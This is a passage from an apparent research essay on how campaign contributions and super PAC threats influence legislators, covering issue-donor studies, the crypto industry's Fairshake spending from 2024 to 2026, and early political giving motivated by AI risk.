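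More attention to AI should reduce the influence of everyone's contributions, including those of people who give because of AI risk. These donors may still benefit if voters want stricter rules, because AI companies have far more money and so would lose more influence. In that case, telling voters about a clause could be a better use of money than contributing to the legislators who will decide on it.

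However, attention to AI in general may not extend to the provisions that these donors care about most. Voters can have strong opinions about chatbots for children or the electricity used by data centres without ever hearing about a rule on testing models for dangerous capabilities. If such a rule stayed obscure while AI became a major election issue, contributions would matter more for its wording than for the vote on the whole bill, and AI companies could use them to weaken the rule as easily as safety donors could to strengthen it.

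## How issue donors differ from other donors

Most research on money in Congress concerns business PACs, so its results may not hold for issue donors, the people and groups who give because of a single issue. Business PACs look for legislators with power over their industry, while issue donors look for candidates who campaign on their issue. Issue donors are more like ordinary partisan donors, who also give to candidates they don't know in other districts and seldom support both parties.

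### Four kinds of donor

The table compares issue donors with three kinds of general donor. Many people fit more than one row.

| | Typical recipient | What the donor wants | If the legislator disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business PAC | Incumbents of either party on the committees that regulate its industry | Access, and a say in the details of laws | Gives less once the legislator loses power over the industry |
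| Party loyalist | The party's candidates in close races | A majority for the party | Keeps giving while the seat is at risk |
| Ideological individual | Like-minded candidates anywhere in the country | Members who vote as the donor would | Gives to someone else |
| Issue donor | Candidates who campaign on the issue | An ally who will work on it | Stops giving, and sometimes funds a rival |

The evidence is clearest for business PACs. In congressional and state legislative elections up to 2012, challengers who won and ran again as incumbents raised about 150% more from business PACs the second time. They raised about 50% more from unions and ideological groups, and no more from individuals. Business PACs also give with little regard to party. When about 100 legislators changed party between 1980 and 2012, their individual donors and ideological groups soon changed to match, but the average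 ideology of the business PACs supporting them hardly moved.

Party loyalists are hard to study because the parties now disagree on so many issues that loyal Democrats and committed liberals usually give to the same candidates.

Issue donors who feel let down can do more than stop giving. In a 2026 primary, a group that opposes AIPAC backed a challenger to Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. EMILY's List made a similar threat when it broke with Kyrsten Sinema. In Semafor's *The anti-AIPAC PAC talks about its 2026 strategy*, the anti-AIPAC group's representative said some candidates had begun to speak up on its issue this cycle, though the group has an interest in saying so.

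### Issue PACs follow what candidates campaign on

An issue PAC could give to members already in office in the hope of access, or it could help elect someone new who cares about the issue. The political scientist Mellissa Meisels tested which strategy issue PACs follow in *Campaign Agendas and Issue Group Strategy in Congressional Primaries*. PACs that want access should give a candidate's stated priorities the most weight when the candidate is an incumbent or has a safe seat, while PACs that want to elect new supporters of their issue should do so among newcomers and in competitive districts.

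Meisels collected the issue pages from the websites of House primary candidates in 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022, using archived copies for the earlier years. Of the 6,274 candidacies, 3,816 had a website with issue positions. She chose nine issues: guns, abortion, the environment, animal rights, police, the elderly, LGBTQ issues, campaign finance and Israel. A candidate counted as campaigning on guns, for example, if the page contained words such as "firearm" or "second amendment". She then added up what each candidate received during the primary from more than 90 PACs devoted to these issues, including the NRA, Planned Parenthood and the League of Conservation Voters.

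Strong candidates might write fuller platforms and also raise more money from everyone, so Meisels compared each candidate's money across the nine issues in the same year. If a candidate campaigned on guns but not animal rights, she checked whether gun PACs were more likely to give than animal rights PACs, after adjusting for how active each set of PACs was that year. The candidate's party, talent, district and fame are the same in both cases, so they can't explain a difference.

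PACs focused on an issue gave to candidates who had not campaigned on it in 5.7% of cases. The rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for candidates who had, an increase of more than 60%, and the average sum was about 30% larger. These figures probably understate how much PACs respond to campaigning, because Meisels counted candidates on both sides of an issue together, and a gun rights group won't fund someone who campaigns for gun control.

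The response differed by type of candidate. The next table gives the figures for competitive districts.

| Candidate | Chance of money from an issue's PACs without campaigning on it | Added chance after campaigning on it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 22.6% | 12.6 points |
| Running for an open seat | 2.2% | 2.7 points |
| Challenger | 1.6% | 1.7 points |

Incumbents gained the most in percentage points, as the access theory predicts, but newcomers' chances more than doubled, so both theories seem partly right. There was no clear difference between candidates in competitive and safe districts.

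Meisels next followed people who ran at least twice and were not incumbents the first time, comparing those who won and ran again as incumbents with those who lost and ran again. Winners who had not campaigned on an issue were 14 percentage points more likely than comparable losers to gain support from that issue's PACs. For winners who had campaigned on it, whom Meisels calls issue champions, the advantage was about twice as large.

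In dollar terms, she estimated that winning raised issue PAC money by about 300% for other members and nearly 2,000% for champions. These percentages are not very reliable because most candidates started at zero, so a first cheque of any size produces an enormous percentage. The doubled advantage is more reliable, although it comes from only about 320 repeat candidacies, and not all of the candidates won.

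PACs might have given to champions simply because of their work in Congress. To test this, Meisels searched the summaries of House bills introduced from 2017 to 2022. Members cosponsored about three more bills on each issue they had campaigned on. Those past their first term were also about 10 percentage points more likely to sponsor a bill on such an issue, compared with a usual rate of 19%. For first-term members, the difference in sponsorship was smaller and could have been due to chance.

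Meisels found that among members past their first term, those who had campaigned on an issue but sponsored no bill on it were 9.5 percentage points more likely to receive money from that issue's PACs in the next primary. Those who had sponsored a bill without campaigning on the issue were 3.6 points more likely, which is not clearly different from zero. For first-term members, the figures were 13.9 points for campaigning alone and 8.7 points for sponsoring a bill alone. She concluded that issue PACs respond far less to bills than to what candidates say in campaigns.

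That conclusion is too strong because, as Meisels notes, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the two effects could be equal. First-term members who had not campaigned on an issue also gained 1.2 points for every extra bill they cosponsored, so ten bills would bring 12 points. Campaigning on an issue seems to attract money even when no bill follows, but it may not attract more than legislative work does.

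Issue PACs have good reasons to pay attention to candidates' platforms. Any candidate can publish one, while only members can introduce bills, and party leaders decide which bills advance. PACs can also quote a candidate's platform when they ask their own supporters for money. If Congress is deadlocked on a subject, an ally in office may be the most a group can hope for.

The results might not apply to a new cause. Meisels left out subjects that few candidates discuss, such as policy towards Cuba, and AI safety would have been excluded for the same reason in the years studied. A candidate who raises AI safety now would stand out more than one who mentions guns, which could make the signal more useful to donors. But a paragraph on a website takes little effort to write, and candidates may learn to include one once they see that it attracts donations.

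### Attention can bring in the money

A candidate who campaigns on an issue may attract donations from PACs focused on that issue and later sponsor bills that the donations did nothing to cause. A study that starts after the campaign would cover only the donations and the bills that followed.

Meisels's figures give an idea of how large this false effect could be. Suppose half of incumbents campaigned on an issue and therefore cosponsor three more bills on it than the others do. If the issue's PACs give to 30% of those who campaigned on it and 20% of the others, recipients will cosponsor about 0.4 more bills on it than non-recipients, even if the money changes nothing.

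That is about 0.04 standard deviations of what members usually cosponsor on an issue, which is small but about as large as the link that Enns and colleagues found between union money and speeches. Their comparison of members with their own past would not remove this effect if a member took up an issue during a campaign and attracted money because of it. Platforms can change in this way, though in Meisels's data more than three-quarters of candidates made the same choice about each issue from one election to the next.

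Meisels also tested whether receiving an issue's PAC money leads candidates to take up the issue. Recipients were no more likely than other candidates to add the issue to their next platform, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one percentage point. This test is limited because recipients were more likely to have the issue in their platform already, in which case they couldn't add it. Recipients also didn't write more words on the issue the next time, but a candidate who already has a full page on guns has little reason to lengthen it. Neither test shows what would happen if donors gave to candidates who had never mentioned their issue, because issue PACs rarely do that.

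Public attention may bring in money in a similar way. *Striking While the Iron Is Hot* (Yang and Williams, 2025) tracked millions of donors' gifts to political organisations around the 2020 presidential election. Left-leaning organisations received more when some issues associated with Democrats were getting a lot of public attention. A member who starts talking about an issue in the same weeks may be reacting to the news, as the donors are.

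### What individual donors want

Issue PACs collect most of their money from individuals, whose motives are harder to observe. In a survey of about 3,000 people who had given to senators seeking re-election in 2012, 71% said it was extremely important that the candidate agreed with them on political issues. Another question found that 56% considered affecting the result extremely important, and 25% said the same about the candidate listening to their concerns. Only 4% said a request from a political group was extremely important, though people may not like to admit that someone else prompted them.

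Donors who cite agreement on issues could mean one issue or twenty, so answers like these don't distinguish issue donors from people with strong general views. They also don't show whether donors act on what they say. Barber, Thrower and Canes-Wrone (2016), in *For Congressional donors, politicians' policy preferences are more important than their party*, compared the policy views of more than 2,800 donors with senators' votes. They included people from a senator's own state and party who had given to some federal candidate but not to that senator, so that they could compare the senator's donors with people who might easily have become donors.

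When three more of a senator's votes matched a donor's views, the donor was about 50% more likely to give. This held for donors of either party, inside or outside the senator's state. Donors were also about 50% more likely to support a senator on a committee that dealt with their profession, but they did not seem to expect special access or favours in return. The voting record had little effect on how much people gave, which depended mostly on their income. Donors who lived in the senator's state gave about $350 more than those outside it.

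These results suggest that donors know something about senators' positions, but they don't show that donors follow individual votes. A senator's general reputation or a group's scorecard could produce the same pattern. The 50% increase is relative, so a person with a 2% chance of giving would have a 3% chance. Across thousands of donors, though, Barber and colleagues estimated that the difference could amount to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which gives senators a reason to keep donors in mind. They quote Brad Miller, a former Democratic congressman from North Carolina, who said that members who worry about fundraising avoid tough questions in hearings if the answers might displease contributors, which would be an effect on attention that voting records could not show.

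Meisels, Clinton and Huber (2024), in *Giving to the Extreme*, used an experiment to separate donors' reasons more cleanly. They wrote to nearly 69,000 people who had donated in the 2018 midterm elections, and 7,335 completed the survey. Each person read descriptions of five invented House candidates from their own party, all in other states, and said how likely they were to contribute to each. The researchers randomly varied each candidate's views, district and opponent.

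When a candidate shared their views and was running in an evenly balanced district, 34% of donors said they would probably give. This fell to 31% if the candidate was somewhat more extreme than the donor, and to 16% if somewhat more moderate. District and opponent mattered about as much as ideology. Donors were 7 percentage points less likely to give if the district leaned towards either party, and about 10 points more likely if the opponent was extreme.

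Before reading the descriptions, 62% of the donors had also said that a candidate's positions mattered more to them when they gave, and 38% had said that the chance of winning did. The two groups then reacted to the invented candidates in nearly the same way, so a campaign learns little when a donor says they give because of issues. But the experiment described each candidate only as more or less liberal or conservative than the donor, so it couldn't have identified donors who care about a single issue, even if many had taken part.

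Gooch and Huber ran a similar experiment using candidates' positions on specific issues. Candidates who held their party's typical positions attracted more donations than those who were more extreme or mixed in some of the other party's positions. A legislator who departs from the party line to please issue donors may therefore lose money from other donors.

The two experiments differ on how much donors like extreme candidates, and actual fundraising gives little support to the idea that extreme candidates raise more money. In a separate working paper, Meisels compared House nominees who had narrowly won their primaries between 1980 and 2020. Extreme and moderate nominees raised similar sums from individuals in the general election. Answers about invented candidates may not reliably predict how donors respond to real campaigns.

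### Whether votes follow donors' opinions

Donors' views differ from those of other voters in their party. According to Broockman and Malhotra's *What Do Partisan Donors Want*, Republican donors are much more conservative than other Republicans on economic questions, and Democratic donors are much more liberal than other Democrats on social ones. Donors can also rank issues differently. For *Mass versus Donor Attitudes on the Importance of Supreme Court Nominations*, Canes-Wrone, Kastellec and Studen (2025) surveyed more than 7,000 donors and found them substantially more likely than others in their party to prioritize these nominations.

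Canes-Wrone and Gibson (2019), in *Developments in Congressional Responsiveness to Donor Opinion*, compared senators' votes on a set of recurring issues with donors' opinions in surveys from 1988 to 1992 and from more recent years. Votes matched donor opinion in the recent period but not in the earlier one. The match was closer for senators with better re-election prospects, which may explain why there was no match in the earlier period, when elections were competitive.

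Canes-Wrone and Miller, in *Out-of-District Contributors and Representation in the US House*, did the same for House members between 2006 and 2016. They used large national surveys that asked people how they would have voted on bills before Congress, on subjects such as trade, taxes and abortion. For each bill, they calculated the share of each party's donors who took the liberal side, then compared these shares with 9,921 votes by 780 members. To limit selection bias, they used the opinions of all the party's donors nationwide, not just a member's own contributors.

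When donor opinion was 10 points more favourable to a position, members were about 8 points more likely to vote for it, after allowing for party and district opinion. A 10-point difference in district opinion was associated with a change of only 4.5 points. The donor figure was 17 points in districts that strongly favoured the member's party and 6 in evenly balanced districts. It was also higher for members who raised most of their individual contributions outside the district.

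Members with safe seats pay more attention to donors, even though they need the money least. Canes-Wrone and Miller attribute this to the parties, which expect House members to raise money for their colleagues as well as themselves. In July 2020 the House Democrats' internal list set combined targets for dues and fundraising of $275,000 for ordinary members and $3.8 million for James Clyburn, the majority whip. Staff told the researchers that members who don't raise money are less likely to get good committee seats.

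The main doubt is whether members were following their donors or their party. When donors and the district disagreed, members sided with donors 81% of the time, but party leaders probably wanted what the donors wanted. Controlling for party membership only partly accounts for this, because leaders press harder on some votes than others.

Committee chairs raise more money from outside their districts, and the researchers used this fact to try to show that such money made members more responsive. But they also say that parties expect members in powerful positions to raise more money. Chairs may therefore pay attention to the party's donors whether or not their own contributors live in the district.

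A political scientist on the Niskanen Center's podcast *How Donor Opinion Distorts American Parties* said other research suggests that members respond most to donors in their own districts. Canes-Wrone and Miller still found a link between members' votes and national donors' opinions after accounting for local donors. But their direct survey measure of local donors' opinions covered only 129 votes, and for the rest they had to use a general ideology score.

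These results cover all donors together, so a donor's opinion on a trade agreement counted the same whether trade was the reason for the gift or the donor had never thought about it. The bills were also prominent enough to appear in polls, while donors with a narrow cause often care about provisions that polls don't cover. If members do follow the average donor, an issue donor whose views are unusual within the party may be competing with that influence.

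### What is distinctive about issue donors

People often say that issue donors give across district lines, give across party lines and care about one outcome. They do give across district lines, but so do many other donors. According to Canes-Wrone and Miller, the median House incumbent received 42% of individual contributions from outside the district in 1990 and 72% in 2010. *Ideologically Sophisticated Donors* (American Journal of Political Science, 2016) reports that almost half of individual donations to members of Congress come from other states. An engineer in California who gives to a candidate in New York because of AI risk is typical in this respect. Issue donors may differ in how they find distant candidates, since many rely on a group that recommends candidates and passes on earmarked gifts.

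The evidence that issue donors cross party lines is weak. Business PACs routinely give to both parties, but individual donors have become less likely to do so since the late 1980s. Many issue groups have also become more closely aligned with one party, as Meisels notes and the NRA's grades show.

Another sign of this in her data is that environmental PACs and abortion PACs tended to support the same candidates (a correlation of 0.61), even though campaigning on one of these issues was only weakly related to campaigning on the other (0.12). Issue PACs apparently choose candidates partly by party, since the best-known groups in both fields support Democrats, and partly by their chances of winning.

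AIPAC still endorses members of both parties, but some Democratic candidates in 2026 proudly refused its money, according to Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026). Individual donors may be more flexible about party than groups are. Jewish Insider's *Anti-Israel left takes a page from AIPAC in spending big in primaries* (2026) reported that American Priorities, a super PAC that opposes AIPAC in Democratic primaries, had taken money from several donors who had also given to Republicans.

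If the parties divide over AI as they did over guns, people who donate because of AI risk will find it as hard to support both parties as gun-issue donors do.

The third claim, that issue donors care about one outcome, has the best support, at least for organised groups. Meisels compared contributions tied to different issues within the same campaign, so general support for the candidate can't explain why gun PACs responded to a platform on guns. But issue PACs also gave more to newly elected members who had never campaigned on their issue, so they value access as well.

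No comparable evidence exists for individuals. Surveys cover whether issues matter to donors, but not whether donors would support a candidate they agreed with on one issue and disagreed with on everything else. Most people would probably say no. A donor who cares most about AI safety can also care about abortion and taxes, and may give only to whichever candidate in one party is best on AI.

### The missing comparison

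No study seems to have compared identical contributions given with and without a stated issue. Kalla and Broockman varied whether an office knew that visitors were donors, but every visitor wanted to discuss the same bill. Meisels observed which candidates issue PACs chose, and Canes-Wrone and Miller measured the opinions of all donors together. None of these studies could separate the effect of the money from the effect of legislators knowing why it was given.

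An experiment could separate the effect of the money from the effect of stating the issue by using three groups of randomly chosen legislators. The first would receive only a contribution. The second would receive the same sum with a short letter explaining that the donor gives because of AI safety, without asking for anything in return. The third would receive only the letter. Researchers would then count bills, hearing questions and requests for information on AI safety over the following two years. Comparing the first two groups would show what stating the issue adds to a contribution, and comparing the last two would show what the money adds to the letter.

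Congress has too few members for this study, but the United States has about 7,400 state legislators, and many of them work on AI bills. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 legislators in each of two groups, and giving each legislator $250 would cost $800,000. State campaigns cost less than congressional ones, so a $250 contribution would matter more, and the results might overstate what donors could achieve in Congress.

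The hardest part would be finding donors willing to give to legislators they had not chosen, including some who oppose them. A group that already plans to support several hundred candidates could avoid this problem by giving to all of them and telling a random subset why. This would detect only a large effect, and only among candidates the group already likes, but it would cost little more than postage.

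## How outside spending rewards and threatens legislators

A group with enough money can influence legislators without spending any of it on their races, because it could spend against any of them in the next election. If the threat works, the group keeps its money and no filing records the influence. The theory is persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. The cryptocurrency industry seemed to frighten Congress after the 2024 elections, then lost its most important vote in 2026 despite record spending.

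### The iceberg theory

Most research treats a contribution as a deal between a donor and a legislator. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) adds the legislator's opponent. In its model, an interest group wants one policy and doesn't care who wins the election. It tells both candidates how much it will give each of them, depending on what both promise. The candidates care only about winning. Promising the policy loses them some votes, because voters dislike it, and campaign money wins votes back.

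Suppose the group will give the stronger candidate $2,000 if she supports its policy, and will give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Agreeing leaves her $12,000 better off relative to her opponent, so she will accept any policy that loses her fewer votes than $12,000 could win. The group also threatens the weaker candidate that if he refuses, it will give the stronger candidate $10,000 instead of $2,000, so he will accept a policy that loses him up to $8,000 worth of votes. If both agree, the group spends $2,000 and obtains $20,000 worth of support, $18,000 of it through threats it never has to carry out.

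In the next table, the threat stays at $10,000 and the gift varies. The last two columns show how much support the group can expect from whoever wins.

| Gift to stronger candidate | Her support | His support | Expected from the winner, even race | Expected from the winner, if she has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $11,600 |
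| $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $18,000 |

The two candidates' support adds up to twice the threat, so a gift only shifts support towards the candidate who receives it. This helps the group if she is likely to win. If her chance of winning is *P*, each dollar given to her adds 2*P* − 1 dollars of expected support. A group that values a dollar's worth of support at five dollars will give only if 5 × (2*P* − 1) is more than 1, that is, if *P* is above 60%. In a closer race it gives nothing, and both candidates still support its policy because of the threat. A researcher who added up contributions would conclude that the group had no influence there.

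Chamon and Kaplan used the idea that donors can threaten to fund an opponent to explain Tullock's puzzle of why companies give so little. In 1998 the federal sugar programme was worth about $1 billion a year to sugar producers, whose 17 PACs gave only $1.2 million to House candidates in that election cycle. But 11 of the PACs held at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could give a candidate. If all 11 had threatened to give that sum to an opponent, every House winner would have faced a threat of $110,000. Over 435 seats, the threats would have totalled about $48 million, or 40 times what the PACs gave.

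This calculation counts the same reserve 435 times. The 17 PACs held about $800,000 between them, enough to carry out a $110,000 threat against seven legislators. The threat is worth $48 million only if few legislators defy it. If a hundred had refused at once, the PACs could not have punished most of them.

Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on House elections from 1984 to 1990, using PACs that gave at least a quarter of their money to each party. The theory implies that such PACs never fund both candidates in the same race, while older models imply that they split their money evenly when the race is close. In races where the winner got 51% of the vote or less, only about 7% of these PACs' money went to matching gifts to both candidates. As the theory implies, these PACs also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close races, while partisan PACs gave more to candidates in close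 races.

A simpler explanation fits the same facts. Business PACs want access to whoever will hold the seat, and funding both candidates might annoy both. Contribution records can't show which explanation is right, because a successful threat leaves no record. The closest thing to direct evidence is how the tobacco industry responded when Democrats backed laws and lawsuits against it. Democrats' share of its PACs' money fell from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, while the total rose almost fourfold. The industry may have been punishing the party, or it may just have moved its money to its remaining allies.

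Contribution limits used to cap the threat at $10,000 per PAC. Since 2010, a super PAC has been able to threaten a legislator with millions of dollars in spending. According to the model, this should increase interest groups' influence, but the largest groups might spend less than before because the threat alone would be enough to influence legislators.

### When a threat should work

An explicit offer like the one in the model could break bribery law, so a real group has to rely on its reputation. Legislators must believe the group has the money and would spend it to defeat them, even though punishing them after a vote can't change the result. The main reason to punish a legislator is to make the group's next threat believable.

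The race also has to be close enough for the money to matter. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, candidates would give up any policy for a slightly better chance of winning, so even a safe incumbent gives in. A real legislator with a safe seat can refuse with little risk, unless the group can find a strong primary challenger.

Complying must also hurt a legislator less than defying the group, much as in Matter and Stutzer's calculation for contributions. If a bill becomes controversial, supporting it can lose a senator more votes than the group's advertising would, even though the group's threat is as large as before.

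For this reason, Chamon and Kaplan applied their theory only to policies on which candidates can change position, such as sugar subsidies. They classed the gun lobby and the groups on both sides of the abortion debate as partisan, because politicians' positions on those issues are fixed. AI safety is closer to sugar, since few members have committed to a position. Chamon and Kaplan also suspected that membership organisations are especially good at making threats, because their criticism of a candidate can prompt many individual donations to the opponent. A donor bloc could therefore threaten a legislator with hard money, but only if the legislator recognised it as a bloc.

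### Does it help to fund both parties?

A popular argument holds that legislators fear a group more if it might oppose either party. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten made it by comparing AIPAC with SEIU, a large service workers' union that supports Democrats. One commenter argued that SEIU has influence only where it spends. AIPAC also has influence elsewhere, in this view, because many politicians avoid certain subjects for fear that it will fund a future challenger. The commenter added that the NRA was strongest when it was willing to support a Democrat against a wavering Republican.

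This reasoning holds for general elections. SEIU will still spend against a Republican who gives it what it wants, and a Democrat who disappoints it knows that it won't support a Republican, so neither has much reason to change. But many districts are so safe for one party that the primary decides who wins, and there a one-party group can threaten legislators by supporting a realistic rival from their own party. Another commenter noted that SEIU often helps decide which Democrat wins in California. Chamon and Kaplan's examples of groups that punished incumbents, the conservative Club for Growth and the liberal MoveOn, mostly acted in primaries.

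AIPAC is weak evidence for the argument. Much of its most visible spending has been in Democratic primaries, where any group loyal to one party could have done the same. Some commenters also doubted that it is unusually powerful. One noted that it ranked 21st of 660 groups in total spending in 2024, when it spent about ten times its usual amount. Another thought it had succeeded because Israel was popular and few voters cared strongly about the subject, so politicians gave up little by agreeing with AIPAC.

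The NRA's history is also hard to interpret. Some commenters thought it lost influence by becoming a Republican group, but the parties' split over guns left politicians less room to change position regardless of what the NRA did. Others thought its power had come from members who reliably vote rather than from money.

### Crypto from 2024 to 2026

The crypto industry set out to make both parties fear it. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, gets most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has one affiliate for Republican candidates and another for Democrats, according to FinTech Weekly. Coinbase gave Fairshake another $25 million in June 2024, days after President Biden vetoed a measure the industry wanted (Rowe, 2024, *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*).

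Fairshake's most important target that year was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the crypto industry's leading critics. Crypto groups spent tens of millions of dollars against him, and he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). It could not have known that its efforts were the cause, because Donald Trump carried Ohio easily on the same day and a Democrat could have lost there without any crypto spending.

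Other groups' money also makes the 2024 results hard to interpret. AIPAC's PAC, super PAC or employees had spent money in 61 of the 65 congressional races that Fairshake entered, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* The overlap is less significant than it looks, because AIPAC's PAC supports so many members that almost any list of races would include many of them. Still, a politician who watched a colleague lose might not have known which group to fear.

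The industry soon got much of what it wanted. On 18 July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens that companies back with dollars or similar assets. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it. A second bill, the Clarity Act, passed the House with 78 Democratic votes. Most House Democrats had opposed similar legislation a year earlier.

By White's count, pro-crypto super PACs held $221 million early in the 2025–26 cycle and had spent $3 million. This fits the iceberg theory, which predicts a large, visible reserve and little spending. Fairshake also drew attention to its reserve by announcing that it had $193 million on 28 January 2026, the day before a Senate committee worked on the Clarity Act.

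The Clarity Act failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026. It would have divided oversight of crypto between two federal agencies, with most going to the smaller one, and opponents thought its rules were too lenient, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). No Democratic senator voted to advance it, although the industry had repeatedly warned of another Ohio, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026). Those who refused included Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election in a closely divided state. Three Republicans also opposed the bill on its merits, including Susan Collins of Maine, who was in a tight race too.

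Days later Fairshake confirmed a $30 million campaign against Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). Brown was out of office and had not voted on the bill. By November crypto groups had spent about $64 million on the race, which Brown won.

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. According to White's breakdown, the figure is so high because Fairshake's candidates were already the favourites in most of the races. They won all 74 of those, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. It did worse in general elections than in primaries, losing three of the four competitive races it entered in November.

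The candidates Fairshake supported won 10 of 18 races, about what chance would produce, but that is too few races to show whether its money had a large effect or none. They might have done worse without the money, because Democrats won control of Congress that year and Fairshake supported Republicans in the most expensive contests.

The spending on favourites makes sense as a reward. It costs little, shows likely winners who supported them, and produces a high win rate that may impress people who don't know which races were close.

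By 2026 the industry looked much less neutral between the parties. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats (Grigera Naón, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, 2026). Fairshake had come under pressure from Republicans who had promoted the industry's bills and who were angry in May that it had not yet said which races it would enter (Axios, *GOP to crypto*, 2026). A group that wants both parties to fear it has to disappoint the party that helps it most. The industry now faces a Democratic Congress that may investigate its ties to Trump (Lang and Price, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

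The tilt towards Republicans can't fully explain the Senate vote, because much of the spending against Democrats came afterwards. The industry's closeness to Trump, whose family had crypto businesses, probably mattered more. It made supporting the bill politically damaging for any Democrat, and some progressive candidates had already beaten primary opponents by attacking their crypto ties.

### Fear, conviction or lobbying

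Members of Congress could have supported crypto bills because they feared Fairshake, because they agreed with the industry, or because its lobbyists negotiated well. A legislator who votes out of fear has little reason to admit it, so accounts of the threat come mostly from journalists, critics and the industry itself. After the 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman told Reuters that "newly elected and current members will have a choice" of either protecting consumers and jobs or fighting progress. This was a warning to legislators, but it isn't evidence that any of them gave in to such threats.

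Some legislators supported the crypto industry before Brown's defeat in Ohio. Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, a critic's list of votes, names 11 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus, including its leader, Chuck Schumer, who sided with the industry in 2024 on how banks account for crypto. Brown's defeat can't have caused those votes, though Fairshake was already raising money. The industry also had committed Republican allies. Bill Hagerty, who introduced the GENIUS Act in the Senate, received $98,000 from crypto executives in 2023 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*. Such donations look more like ordinary support for an ally than a response to fear.

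Ordinary bargaining helps explain why the GENIUS Act passed and the Clarity Act failed. The GENIUS Act appeared to forbid interest on stablecoins, which helped persuade traditional banks not to fight it hard. The Republicans who opposed the Clarity Act said it might reduce lending by community banks.

The main quantitative evidence comes from *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies the votes of 212 House Democrats on both bills. For each member, it adds up crypto money from three election cycles. About two-thirds of the total was advertising by Fairshake and other super PACs. The paper controls for ideology, the share of households earning more than $200,000 and the share of Hispanic residents, which may matter because the industry promised cheaper ways to send money abroad.

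Each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act. The figure for the Clarity Act was 0.1%, which was borderline statistically significant. The effect is small for most members, though Ferguson and colleagues thought it too large to neglect. A Democrat with a 50% chance of supporting the GENIUS Act would go to about 50.5% with $10,000 and 55% with $100,000. More than half of the Democrats had received less than $10,000, and four-fifths had received less than $100,000. The estimate would imply a large change, to almost 90%, only for the few who received around $1 million.

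Even these figures may overstate the effect of money, because Fairshake chose members who already supported crypto, and a general ideology score doesn't capture opinions on stablecoins. They may also understate it, because a threat can influence members who receive nothing. If every Democrat had been equally afraid of Fairshake, the money each received would not predict their votes. The study also could not show how members vote after an attack. Crypto super PACs had run negative ads against several House candidates, but only one of them was serving in that Congress.

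The study also found that members in close districts were no more likely to support either bill than members in safe ones, after controlling for the other factors. If legislators had feared attack advertising in the general election, those with the narrowest margins should have been the most likely to support the bills. Some may have feared a primary challenge instead, and general-election margins don't measure that risk.

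The votes suggest that the threat had a modest effect at best and mattered mostly when legislators risked little by agreeing. Few voters were following stablecoins in 2025, and Democrats could support the bill without much trouble. By September 2026 that had changed, and every Democratic senator joined in refusing to support the same industry, even though it had more money. Most of them were years away from an election, so Fairshake could not have punished more than a few of them that autumn.

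AI companies have since set up super PACs on Fairshake's model, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) describes. Threats have a drawback for donors who want more attention to AI safety, though it isn't evident from the crypto votes. A frightened legislator can do nothing and satisfy a group that wants to stop a bill, but drafting an AI safety bill or preparing for a hearing takes months of work, and a member who does it only out of fear can easily do it badly.

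The clearest sign of a threat may therefore be that legislators say less about an issue. Nobody seems to have checked whether crypto's critics in Congress spoke about it less after Brown lost in 2024. Senators would be the best group to study because only a third of them face voters in any one election. If fear kept critics in the Senate quiet, those due to run in 2026 should have cut back more than those with four more years to serve.

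## Who gives money because of AI risk, and how

Most known donors who give because of AI risk work at AI companies or in the small research community around them. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given well over $1 million directly to federal campaigns by spring 2026, though not all of it because of AI. Super PACs that favour AI safeguards have spent far more, and the largest network gets about four-fifths of its money from donors the public can't identify.

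### The 2022 precedent

The first large attempt to elect someone who would work on catastrophic risks focused more on pandemics than on AI. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC for candidates who took pandemic preparedness seriously. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them worry about both engineered pandemics and advanced AI because they think either might kill a large share of humanity.

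Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and was running in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had never held office. A super PAC close to the House Democratic leadership added about $1 million, and several of his opponents jointly condemned that PAC for interfering. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, while Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%. He received roughly 13,000 votes, so the two super PACs spent more than $800 per vote.

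Many effective altruists had also given to Flynn directly. One of them later wrote that the campaign hadn't lost for lack of money, and that donors should find out early whether voters like a candidate. This donor now looks for people who have already won a local election, a criterion that Alex Bores met as a sitting state legislator.

Giving motivated by AI risk had depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune, which he lost within days when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury convicted him of fraud. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. More people give now, but a handful still provide most of the publicly traceable money.

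### Gifts from people who build AI

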